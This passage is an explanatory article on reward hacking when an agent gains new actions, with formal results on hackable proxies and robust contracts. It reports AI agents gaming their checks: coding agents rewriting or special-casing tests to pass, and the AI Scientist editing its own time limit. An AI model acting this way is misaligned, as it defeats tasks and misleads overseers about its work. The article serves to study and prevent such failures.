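# Reward functions outgrown by an agent's expanding repertoire of actions

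## How an agent comes to outgrow its reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives numbers that grade its actions or their results. A rule called the reward function produces these numbers, and training makes the behaviour that earns high numbers more frequent. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that learns to put away a mug. The robot gains reward for bringing the mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it.

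The person who writes a reward function usually has a fairly definite idea of what the agent will do. The agent may later act in ways that person never considered, because it receives new tools, finds an unnoticed use for an old one, or builds something of its own. The reward function still scores this behaviour, and it will give high scores to some outcomes nobody wants.

### Rewards, policies and actions

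Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, set out the standard formal model, the Markov decision process. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function $r$ that gives a number $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later reward count for less. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each situation, possibly with some randomness. Its value from a starting state is the total reward it can expect:

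$$V_\pi(s) = E_\pi\left[R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \cdots\right]$$

Here $R_0$, $R_1$, $R_2$ and so on are the rewards for the successive actions of an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$, and $E_\pi$ is the average over all possible random outcomes.

Training searches for the highest-value policy among those whose actions are all in $A$. If $A$ grows, the best policy can change even though $r$ still gives every old action the same number.

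Most reward functions used in practice are programs that read a result, such as a game score or a test report, and return a number regardless of how the agent got there. They therefore give no error when the agent does something new, although in the formal definition $r$ has no value for a new action until somebody supplies one.

The true reward is the number the designer would give after learning and weighing every consequence. It is rarely available during training, so designers use a proxy reward, which only approximates it. In the dungeon game NetHack, winning is so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning learns nothing, so researchers commonly train on the game's score instead. Dharna and colleagues report that in a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters. This is called reward hacking, which means gaining proxy reward in ways that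 fail to achieve what the designer wanted or that harm it.

An agent's action set is everything it can do at a given time, including combinations of simpler actions. The anticipated action set is the actions the designer had in mind when writing the reward. An uncovered action is one the agent can take that is outside the anticipated set. The agent still earns a reward for an uncovered action, but that reward is not based on any judgement of the action's worth.

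An affordance, a term from psychology, is something a situation allows an agent to do. Gaver (1991), in *Technology Affordances*, stressed that affordances exist whether or not anyone perceives them. For example, a pit affords falling even when brush conceals it. Affordances also depend on who is acting, since a cat door affords passage to a cat but not to its owner. The fact that a situation affords an action doesn't mean the agent should take it. Khetarpal and colleagues point out that a coffee machine affords making coffee even to someone who ought to go to sleep soon.

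### A coding agent that can edit its tests

Suppose a company trains an agent to repair a faulty program. The proxy reward is the share of visible tests that pass, while the true reward is the share of users' cases in which the program works. The designer has the first three rows of this table in mind.

| What the agent does | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the program alone | 0.4 | 0.4 |
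| Writes a partial patch | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| Makes a full repair | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Edits the tests | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The proxy slightly overrates the partial patch, but this does no harm here because it still ranks the three actions correctly. Then the agent gains write access to the test file and can rewrite the tests to pass regardless of what the program does. Doing so leaves the program broken, so users are back at 0.4.

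Training that once led the agent to repair the program fully now leads it to edit the tests, which raises proxy reward by 0.1 and lowers true reward by 0.5. The reward function has not changed, and an audit of the first three rows would give the same clean result as before. The agent could also repair the program and edit the tests, but that earns 1.0 as well, so adding the repair brings no extra proxy reward. Theorists call a proxy hackable when one policy scores strictly higher than another on the proxy but strictly lower on the true reward, a definition that *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates.

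In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small environment with nearly this structure. A language model receives two files. One holds an arithmetic puzzle, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and the other checks the answer. The proxy reward is 1 if the checking file reports success. The true reward is 1 only if the answer solves the original puzzle, and the researchers did not use this reward in training.

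Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat, while the other six got better at the puzzle. The researchers then took models that had not learned to cheat and, before reinforcement learning, trained them on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, about 1.2 percent of which happened to contain cheating. After reinforcement learning, one model with 7 billion parameters cheated on 96.3 percent of problems in the final evaluation, every time by changing the test file. Another model of similar size cheated on almost none. So write access makes cheating possible and the reward favours it, but whether an agent learns to cheat also depends on what it has seen before. Khalifa and colleagues note that developers have also encountered this form of test tampering in production training.

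*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) varied agents' access to the tests used to score their code. It altered coding tasks so that the tests contradicted the written specification and an agent could pass only by cheating. Agents could edit the tests, only read them, or not see them at all. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Read-only access restored those scores and prevented edits to the tests, but some agents still cheated in other ways, such as writing code that recognises a particular test and returns the expected answer. These agents had already finished training, so the experiment measures how they use their access and provides little evidence about what they would learn from further training on a reward.

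### Four ways a repertoire grows

Giving an agent write access to a file often allows it to do more than the person granting access intended. The AI Scientist, a system that automates machine-learning research, had permission to write and run code under a two-hour time limit. When one experiment ran over, the system edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. Dharna and colleagues show the change from two hours to four. No training reward was rising in this case, so it illustrates only that permission to run code also allowed the system to change the time limit.

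An agent can also find unexpected uses for equipment it has had all along. Researchers trained a controller to hold plasma steady in a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor, by adjusting magnetic coils. To the physicists' astonishment, it succeeded by using coils that had been available to it from the start but were meant for a different purpose. This put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. Human engineers knew not to use the coils this way, but nobody had given the controller that constraint.

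An agent's control can become finer. An agent that plays the building game Minecraft through a keyboard and mouse has far more possible inputs than one with a short menu of commands. The agent in Dharna and colleagues' account clicked on an item in the recipe book and closed the inventory before the crafting grid filled. The item then appeared in the inventory although the agent had not made it and could not use it, and the reward function counted it as obtained. With a single indivisible "craft" command, the agent could not have chosen an item without making it. This agent had fine control from the outset, so the case compares interfaces rather than showing a change over time, but an agent that gained such control later could trigger the same error.

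Finally, an agent can build tools or combine actions it already has. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiding team learned to lock ramps in place so that the seekers could not use them to get over walls. The seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, jump on top of the box, and ride it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents move themselves even when they were not touching the ground. Such combinations are hard to list in advance, partly because one action can reveal the next. Gaver calls actions revealed in this way sequential affordances. For example, a person has to grasp a door handle to feel that it turns.

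*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) observes that a task description tells an agent what to do without listing every action it may or may not take, and that real deployments surround the agent with files and tools. Fixed tests have the same limit, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), because they cannot cover all the interactions open to an agent. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) predicts that the same model with more tools should do worse on whatever its score leaves out. This prediction assumes that the agent still receives a single score while the number of things that can go well or badly grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools. Some toolsets may not meet the growth assumption, and the prediction is a proposed experiment, not yet a result.

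*context disaster*, a wiki page on the Alignment Forum, describes an older form of this worry as "more options, more problems". The best policy in a narrow space of options serves people well, but the best policy for the same goal in a wider space does not. In its example, a system with the goal of producing smiles starts by making people happy, because that is the best method available. Later the system can manufacture tiny molecular smiley faces, and its plan no longer involves making people happy. The example is deliberately extreme, but it has the same structure as the table above.

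### Failures with other causes

A reward can wrongly score even actions that its author expected. Suppose the visible tests had given the partial patch 0.95 and the full repair 0.9. The agent would then choose partial patches even without a new tool, and better tests would fix the problem.

In the well-known case of the boat-racing game CoastRunners, researchers used the game's score as the reward, assuming it would reflect finishing the race. Much of the score came from hitting targets along the course, and the targets reappeared. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three of them repeatedly. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, yet its average score was 20 percent above that of human players. The designers expected the agent to steer and hit targets, but they rewarded targets too heavily. The boundary between a badly chosen reward and an outgrown one is blurry,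 since the endless circling could also be described as an unforeseen combination of known actions. A workable check is whether the reward correctly ranks the behaviours its author considered. If it doesn't, the fault predates any growth in the repertoire.

Goal misgeneralization is a different failure, in which the reward is right but the agent learns another goal that coincided with it in training. In the standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers train an agent to fetch a coin that always lies in the same place. When they move the coin, the agent competently navigates to the wrong spot. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reproduces the effect in a language model, which learned to pick an answer by its position because the correct answer had always been option A.

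The reward record helps distinguish goal misgeneralization from test editing. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and accumulated negative reward. That failure is visible in the reward log, whereas an agent that edits its tests receives a perfect 1.0.

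That difference affects whether further training helps. In another of their experiments, an agent learned to chop trees faster than they could grow back, and its reward fell to almost nothing for a long stretch. Much as in the cases above, the problem came from the agent's increased skill, but the reward was correct, and the agent eventually learned from the low reward to leave some trees standing. An agent that edits its tests gets no low reward to learn from. A single system can have both a faulty reward and a mislearned goal, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, so finding one does not rule out the other.

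### Why an uncovered action may be welcome

In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move so strange that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. Move 37, as it is now known, was a shoulder hit on the fifth line of the board, while players learn to make shoulder hits on the third or fourth. The move was as unexpected as anything in the sections above, but it was good because AlphaGo's goal was to win, which was also what its designers wanted. With the proxy so close to the designers' goal, there was hardly any room for a surprising move to do harm.

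In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues place AlphaGo's Move 37 at one end of a spectrum of unexpected solutions. At the other end is a robot arm that was meant to stack a red block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that they have no objective way to distinguish the two kinds of solution.

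A real discovery and a bug in the simulator can look much the same at first, and it sometimes takes days of work to tell which one the agent has found. The physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that designed quantum-optics experiments and added each useful arrangement to its own toolbox. Krenn expected the available parts to yield entangled states of at most nine dimensions, but the program returned one with ten. He realised only after long discussions with his adviser that the program had used a technique from the early 1990s that he had not known about.

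The coding agent can also take good actions that the reward function doesn't cover. With write access, it could add tests that the designer forgot. Suppose 18 of 20 tests pass, for a reward of 0.9, and the agent adds two tests that fail because they expose real faults. Now 18 of 22 pass, and the reward drops to 0.82. The reward function fails to account for this action, as it did for the other one, but this time the reward is too low, so a designer who watches only for suspiciously high rewards will miss the error.

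### The order of work

The designer writes the reward first, while the agent still has few enough actions to reason about. Testing comes next, with extra actions added on purpose, because a mistake is easiest to fix before training has reinforced it. Training itself then expands the repertoire, especially in open-ended learning, which aims to keep producing new behaviour or tasks indefinitely. Detection has to run throughout training and continue once the agent is in use. It may rely on a monitor, which is a program or model that reads an agent's actions or written reasoning and flags suspect ones.

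When an agent finds an action that the reward does not cover, the designer can rewrite the reward, keep the action as an improvement, or harden the environment, which means changing it so that the action is no longer possible. The tokamak team chose hardening: they took the coils away from the controller and trained it again. After any of these responses, the earlier checks may no longer hold. In the first version of the hide-and-seek game, the playing field had no edge, and the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it indefinitely. The researchers fenced the field and penalised agents for leaving it, after which the seekers learned to surf on boxes.

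## Checking what a reward guarantees when actions are added

The coding agent's designer found that the proxy ranked three actions correctly. How much that check guarantees depends on which policies the agent could end up with. Skalse, Howe and colleagues made this dependence exact in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022).

Write $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ for the total proxy reward and total true reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect. The proxy is hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

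$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable on that set. A tie on either reward does not count against it.

Hackability therefore depends on the set of policies and the environment as well as the reward. A reward function that is unhackable on one set of policies can be hackable on a larger one, so adding an action can break a guarantee of unhackability. The new action enlarges the set because the agent can still follow every old policy by never using it. As long as the old actions keep their effects, any pair of policies that made the proxy hackable before will still do so, which means that adding actions can't make a hackable proxy unhackable.

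### The coding agent again

Suppose first that the agent always takes the same one of its three original actions. Both rewards rank a full repair (0.9) first, the partial patch second, and leaving the program alone (0.4) last, so the proxy is unhackable on this set.

If the agent can choose at random, it can leave the program alone 42 percent of the time and repair it 58 percent of the time. This policy has an expected score of 0.42 × 0.4 + 0.58 × 0.9 = 0.69 on both rewards. Switching from it to the partial patch raises the proxy reward to 0.70 but lowers the true reward to 0.65. Allowing random choice therefore makes the proxy hackable, even though the actions and their scores are the same as before.

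The proxy and the true reward can disagree because they space the scores differently. The partial patch is 60 percent of the way from leaving the program alone to repairing it on the proxy, but only 50 percent on the true reward. A mixture of those two actions that repairs the program between 50 and 60 percent of the time therefore scores worse than the patch on the proxy and better on the true reward. The possible loss is small, though. The proxy scores the patch 0.05 too high and the other two actions exactly, so a switch that raises the proxy lowers the true reward by less than 0.05, if at all.

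Then the agent gains the ability to edit the tests. The proxy is now hackable even if the agent always takes a single action, and switching from full repair to test editing lowers the true reward by ten times the earlier limit. Any proxy score up to 0.7 for test editing, even an inaccurate one, would have kept the order of these fixed choices intact. But the tests automatically give it 1.0, and the designer had no reason to check that score.

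### Policies that can vary freely

Mixing causes the same problem much more generally. Skalse and colleagues consider environments with finitely many states and actions, and policy sets that contain an open set, meaning that they include some policy along with every policy that results from slightly adjusting its probabilities. They prove that if two reward functions are unhackable on such a set, then either they order all its policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. (The paper's abstract mentions only the second possibility.) A proxy that ignores some, but not all, of the distinctions the true reward makes between policies is therefore always hackable on such a set.

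The theorem covers the set of all policies that choose actions at random, with probabilities set by the current state. It also covers the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best achievable value, and the set of those that nearly always take one particular action in each state. It therefore still applies if a designer assumes that the agent will be competent or will explore only a little.

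If two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant, some policy is best on both and another is worst on both. An agent that picks a whole policy at random at the start and then sticks to it can mix these two in any proportion. Any other policy has the same proxy value as one such mixture and the same true value as a possibly different one. For the partial patch, the mixtures contained 60 percent full repair for the proxy and 50 percent for the true reward. Whenever the two percentages differ, the rewards rank the policy and any mixture between those percentages in opposite orders, which unhackability rules out. The percentages must therefore agree for every policy, so the two rewards order all policies identically.

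Most agents instead make a fresh random choice at each step, which can have quite different results. In a hallway, picking a direction once takes the agent to one end, while choosing left or right anew at every step makes it wander. To cover this case, Skalse and colleagues use visit counts. The visit count $F^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less. The value of a policy is then

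$$J_r(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a).$$

A policy's total reward is like a shopping bill in which the rewards are prices and the visit counts are quantities. The total is linear, so one more visit always adds the same amount. Unless two price lists differ only in scale or by an adjustment that affects every possible basket equally, a shopper can swap a little of one item for another and make one bill rise while the other falls. An open set of policies always leaves room for such a small swap.

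The coding example has only one step, so the visit counts are the probabilities of the actions. A useful proxy is unhackable there only if it equals a constant plus a positive multiple of the true reward for every action. Even if the proxy has scored every old action exactly, any error in the new action's score breaks the guarantee.

### Fixed lists of policies

Skalse and colleagues found, however, that for a finite set of policies, such as all policies that involve no randomness, every true reward has a proxy that is unhackable, does not give every policy the same value, and orders the policies differently from the true reward. Their original statement required only that two policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition to require that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. With just two policies, for instance,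 a proxy can only rank them as the true reward does, reverse that ranking, or give them equal value, so no proxy meets all three conditions.

The proof starts from the true reward and gradually changes it into its opposite. Two policies must tie before their order can reverse, so stopping at the first tie gives a proxy under which some policies that differed in true reward are now equal, but no pair has reversed order. The condition on visit counts makes it possible to change the reward this way without all the policies ever tying at once.

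The theorem guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but not that the one a designer has written is suitable. There may also be few suitable proxies. Skalse and colleagues examined a world with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies. Those policies can be ordered in 24 ways, but reward functions can produce only 12 of them. In each of those 12 orderings, only one pair of policies can be tied without tying all four.

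One of their examples shows how a proxy can be safe for one set of actions but not for a larger one. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 in true reward, but the proxy gives no reward for the kitchen. This proxy is unhackable as long as the robot makes a fixed choice of rooms, because the kitchen is worth no more than any room the proxy rewards. Suppose the robot can then also clean a garage, which is worth 1 in true reward and nothing under the proxy. Cleaning the kitchen and garage scores 0 on the proxy and 2 in true reward, while cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both. The two unrewarded rooms are together worth more than the attic, so switching from them to the attic raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

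Checking every policy soon becomes impractical as actions are added. An agent with two actions in each of ten states has 1,024 deterministic policies, and a third action in each state raises the number to 59,049. Researchers can instead prove a result about only a few policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which uses a looser definition of hacking based on correlation under a trusted policy, compares only that policy with the one that is best on the repaired proxy. A new action can change which policy is best on the proxy, and the comparison must then be redone.

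### Rewards that leave out something people value

Many proxies are wrong because they omit whatever is hard to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed such omissions in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, people value several attributes of the world, but the proxy depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value.

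If optimisation of the proxy converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. Otherwise the agent could reduce it a little more and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. The outcome may still be acceptable if the floors are high, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ask when it becomes arbitrarily bad for every choice of omitted attributes. This happens if at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor and if changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The exact form of the second condition is that the feasible states above any given level of utility form a compact set, which here means that every attribute stays bounded. Diminishing returns are a typical reason why this condition holds, since each further improvement is worth less and takes more resources.

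If an agent can't change the attributes its proxy reward omits, and the proxy values the other attributes as people do, then every gain in proxy reward is provably an equal gain in utility. A new action can remove this guarantee by letting the agent change an omitted attribute.

Their example is a system that recommends content. People value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being are at 5 each, and the system cannot change the last two. Maximising the proxy then raises revenue and engagement to 5 each, which increases utility from 12 to 20, the highest value possible.

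Now suppose the system gains the ability to write posts itself, which lets it reduce diversity and well-being to their minimum of zero. Revenue and engagement rise to about 7.1 each, so the proxy rises from 10 to 14.1 while utility falls from 20 to 14.1. The trade-off between engagement and well-being had no practical effect until the system could write posts. Similarly, omitting the accuracy of the tests from the coding agent's reward did no harm until the agent could write to the test file.

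Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in their model, updating the proxy frequently can also keep utility rising if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the updates. A tool that lets the agent work much faster could violate the second condition even if it affects no new attribute.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* applies a related model to tools, and its prediction depends on counting pairs of tools. With $T$ tools, it assumes at least $T + \alpha T(T-1)/2$ aspects of quality, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of pairs that interact. If all pairs interact, 10 tools give 55 aspects and 20 tools give 210. A team that checks five aspects per tool would then cover 50 of 55 aspects with 10 tools, but only 100 of 210 with 20. The argument is plausible for evaluators that check separate items. It is weaker for an evaluator that judges the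 whole outcome. The model treats such an evaluator as covering only one aspect because it returns one number, but the true reward is also one number and covers every aspect.

### From hackable to hacked

Almost every proxy is hackable by this definition, yet plenty of training runs go well. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition covers any pair of policies, however unlikely training is to find them. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change would earn little proxy reward and a great deal of true reward. This technically makes its proxy hackable, but nobody needs to worry about training moving the robot away from that policy.

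In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues measured how often the harm occurs. They generated small environments, such as grids and trees, with random pairs of true and proxy rewards, and optimised the proxy increasingly hard. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true reward ended up below a level it had reached earlier. Hackable proxies therefore often do no such harm, but the figure is a poor guide to how likely the harm is in a real task, where people choose the rewards and the agent has far more actions.

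Their explanation is geometric. The possible visit counts form a solid shape with flat sides, and each reward defines a direction in which value rises fastest. Optimisation moves in the proxy's direction until it hits a side, then slides along it. If the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, optimisation that starts inside the shape increases the true reward at first. After hitting a side, the path may turn enough for the true reward to fall.

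The coding agent follows this pattern if it starts by choosing each of its four actions equally often and always takes the steepest route:

| Stage | Leave alone | Patch | Repair | Edit tests | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Stops leaving the program alone | 0% | 21% | 36% | 43% | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Stops patching | 0% | 0% | 40% | 60% | 0.96 | 0.60 |
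| End | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.40 |

A designer who measured the true reward early on would see it improving, even as test editing became more common.

Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for stopping in time, which needs an upper limit on the angle between the two directions. In their experiments the rule prevented every such drop, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. A new action can also invalidate the limit. The angle is about 7 degrees for the coding agent's three original actions but about 71 degrees once test editing is added, so a rule set for the smaller angle no longer guarantees anything.

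In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), Moya, Thornley and Lin give an exact condition for training in which an automatic checker accepts or rejects each answer. Let $p$ be the share of answers that the checker accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are actually wrong. Assuming that the checker accepts every correct answer, the share of correct answers is $p(1-q)$. In an idealised, smooth version of training, reward rises while correctness falls over some stretch exactly when, at some moment,

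$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}.$$

The left side is the correctness lost when a larger share of accepted answers is wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained from accepting more answers. For example, if acceptance rises from 80 to 82 percent while the wrong share of accepted answers rises from 10 to 15 percent, correct answers fall from 72 to about 70 percent.

Part of the pressure towards wrong answers grows with $q$, because training reinforces the answers the model produces. This fits the Countdown-Code results, in which a few cheating examples before reinforcement learning made a large difference for one model. Whether a new action leads to hacking therefore depends partly on how likely the agent is to try it.

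The theorems also don't show how large the loss is. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* points out that a hackable proxy may still produce an agent that is better than no agent at all. In the coding example, an agent that edits the tests leaves users no better or worse off than they would be without it. The size of the scoring error doesn't reliably indicate the size of the loss either. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a proxy that gives a small reward for reaching a stepping stone towards the real goal. Reaching the goal sends the agent into a long wait, so it earns more on average by staying at the stepping stone forever.

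Skalse and colleagues suggest taking size into account by ignoring reversals that lose less than a chosen amount of true reward. With a tolerance of 0.05, the coding agent's proxy passes for its three original actions, even when the agent mixes them. The proxy still fails by a wide margin when test editing is added. This version of the check is more useful to a designer, but the designer must estimate the new action's true reward, and therefore what the action does.

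*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* examines how errors in that second estimate affect the ranking of policies. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the predicted probability of any outcome of an action is off by at most $\delta$. Then the predictions can't reverse two policies by more than $\varepsilon$ on both the predicted and the actual values, provided that

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} < \sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}.$$

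The left side is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter to the agent. With $\delta = 0.001$ and ten steps, this limits reversals to about 0.1 out of a possible total of 10. With a hundred steps and the same $\delta$, the limit is about 10 out of 100, which is ten times as large a share of the total. If nobody has measured a tool's effects, the designer has no value of $\delta$ to put into the formula.

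## Writing a reward before all the actions are known

A designer who can't yet estimate what a new tool does can still look for the reward that does best in the worst case. Economists have solved a version of this problem in which an employer decides how to pay a worker without knowing everything the worker can do. Carroll (2015) proved in *Robustness and Linear Contracts* that the employer does best in the worst case by paying a fixed share of output.

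### Paying a worker whose options are unknown

In Carroll's model, the employer offers a contract that sets the pay for each level of output. The worker then chooses an action. Each action has a cost to the worker, such as effort, and a probability of producing each level of output. The employer sees the output but not the action.

The employer knows that the worker can take the actions in some set $A_0$. The worker may also have other actions, and the employer has no idea how likely any of them is to be available. The employer therefore judges a contract by its guarantee, which is the lowest expected profit the employer could get from it across all action sets that contain $A_0$.

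The theorem states that, among contracts that involve no random draw, one of the form

$$w(y) = \alpha y$$

has the highest guarantee. Here $y$ is output, $w(y)$ is pay, and $\alpha$ is a fixed share between 0 and 1. The known actions can be of any kind, as long as at least one of them produces more than it costs.

The theorem also assumes that both sides care only about their average gain, not risk, and that pay can't be negative. It assumes that no action has a negative cost, so the worker gains from an action only through pay, and that a worker who is indifferent between two actions picks the one the employer prefers.

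The rule against negative pay is essential because, without it, the employer could sell the business to the worker for a fixed sum paid in advance. The worker would keep all the output and so have every reason to choose the most productive action, and the employer would bear no risk.

Carroll shows that the result still holds if the worker has at most one action the employer doesn't know about, so a single new tool is enough to produce the worst case. But the result can fail if the employer assumes that any unknown action will resemble the known ones.

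### A share compared with a bonus

Suppose the employer knows of one productive action, which has an expected output of 10 and costs the worker 2. With a share $\alpha$, the worker expects to gain $10\alpha - 2$ from it. Extra options can't make the worker worse off, so the worker's expected pay is at least $10\alpha - 2$ whatever they end up doing. For each unit of pay, the employer keeps $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ units of output. The employer's guarantee is therefore

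$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,(10\alpha - 2) = 12 - 10\alpha - \frac{2}{\alpha}.$$

The guarantee is highest, at about 3.06, when $\alpha = \sqrt{2/10}$, or about 0.447. In general, for a known action with expected output $E$ and cost $c$, the best share is $\sqrt{c/E}$ and the guarantee is $(\sqrt{E}-\sqrt{c})^2$.

Suppose the employer instead pays a bonus of 4.47 whenever output reaches 5, and that the known action always reaches it. The worker still gets the same expected pay from the known action as before, and gains 2.47 after costs. But the worker may have another action that costs nothing and produces 5 with probability 0.553 and nothing otherwise. Its expected pay is 0.553 × 4.47, just above 2.47, so the worker prefers it. The employer keeps 0.53 when the action succeeds and nothing when it fails, for an average of about 0.29.

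| Contract | Profit from the known action | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of output | 8.00 | 0 |
| 44.7 percent of output | 5.53 | 3.06 |
| 70 percent of output | 3.00 | 2.14 |
| Bonus of 4.47 if output reaches 5 | 5.53 | 0.29 |

An employer who was sure the worker had no other productive action would offer 20 percent, which just covers the worker's cost. But the worker then gains nothing from the known action, and would switch to any costless action that produced even a little. By offering 44.7 percent instead, the employer gives up 2.47 of profit in the expected case but gains protection against new actions. The bonus costs the employer just as much but gives hardly any protection.

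Carroll's proof takes any contract and finds a fixed share of output that guarantees the employer at least as much. On a graph of the bonus contract, with output on the horizontal axis and pay on the vertical axis, pay is zero until output reaches 5, then jumps to 4.47. If an action has random results, its expected output and pay are a weighted average of points on this graph. The worker will refuse any action with expected pay below 2.47. Among the rest, the worst for the employer is the one with the least expected output for expected pay of 2.47, and it lies on the straight line from the origin to the point where the bonus starts.

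That line is a contract that pays 89.4 percent of output. It never pays less than the bonus, so the worker expects at least as much from the known action as before. Pay and profit now rise together at a fixed rate. This contract guarantees the employer about 0.82, and lowering the share to 44.7 percent raises the guarantee to 3.06. The same construction works for other contracts. If the line starts above zero, the employer can drop the constant payment, which costs money without affecting the worker's choice.

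### Pass/fail graders

A pass/fail grader resembles the bonus. It gives the same reward to a barely passing result as to an excellent one, so an agent that gains a new action can use it to switch from excellent results to barely passing ones without losing reward.

One part of Carroll's problem disappears in training, because reward isn't money and costs the designer nothing. The designer doesn't need to balance incentives against pay and can put as much weight on output as they like. Suppose the reward is $\alpha y$ minus any cost that training charges, such as a penalty for long answers, and take the same known action as before. If training finds the highest-reward action, its expected output is at least

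$$10 - \frac{2}{\alpha},$$

whatever actions the agent gains. With $\alpha = 1$ this is 8, and with $\alpha = 10$ it is 9.8. Under a pass/fail reward with the threshold at 5, expected output could fall from 10 to 5 without any loss of reward, even if training charged no costs. An agent that hasn't found the highest-reward action has neither guarantee.

The case against pass/fail graders is weaker when a task has only two outcomes. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, note that the best contract in that case is already a fixed share. An answer to an arithmetic puzzle is either right or wrong, so a pass/fail reward loses nothing. But a program that passes its tests may still be slow or hard to maintain, so a reward that measures speed and maintainability gives better protection.

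Carroll also covers contracts based on several measurements. If the employer knows a minimum cost for reaching each combination of average measurements, the best contract is a weighted sum of the measurements plus a constant. A reward that adds scores for correctness and speed has this form, although the theorem assumes that the employer knows those minimum costs.

### When measured output is wrong

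Carroll's model assumes that the output that determines the worker's pay is exactly what the employer values. An agent that can edit its tests breaks this assumption, and the guarantee then covers only the share of tests that pass. Carroll similarly warns that the model doesn't suit workers who could steal the output.

A weaker guarantee still holds if the designer can limit how far any action, including unknown ones, can inflate the measurement. Suppose a known action has a measured output of $m$, training applies no penalties to actions, and no action can make measured output exceed true output by more than $b$. The highest-reward action then has a true output of at least $m - b$. For the coding agent, a full repair has a measured output of 0.9. If the tests can overstate true output by at most 0.05, true output can't fall below 0.85. Editing the tests inflates the measurement by 0.6, which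 lowers the guarantee to 0.3, less than the agent would achieve by leaving the program alone. Putting more weight on the tests doesn't help because it also raises the reward for editing them, so the designer has to make them harder to alter.

The economists Holmström and Milgrom showed that when some valuable work has no measure, an employer may do better to weaken the incentive for work that is easy to measure. For example, a school might pay teachers a fixed salary, because pay based on test scores would draw their effort away from creative problem-solving. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) draw on this result to suggest that a self-driving car may likewise need a weaker reward for speed if its reward for cooperating with other drivers is unreliable.

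Putting more weight on measured output helps when the measurement captures everything of value, but it can do harm when the agent has other work that the measurement misses. In that case, a weaker reward helps only if something else still motivates the agent to do the other work. Teachers may care about their pupils, but an agent trained on one reward has no such motive unless the designer or earlier training supplied it.

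Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also discuss selling a business to its worker, which for an AI system would mean giving it the true reward. Nobody can write that reward down in full, so they propose an approximation. A system that labels photographs on a social network could also be rewarded based on the network's size, its advertising revenue and any bad publicity. A labelling error that offends people would probably affect several of these. The system would have fewer ways to gain reward while harming the company, but it might be able to manipulate each new measurement.

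### Random shares, observed actions and hidden ones

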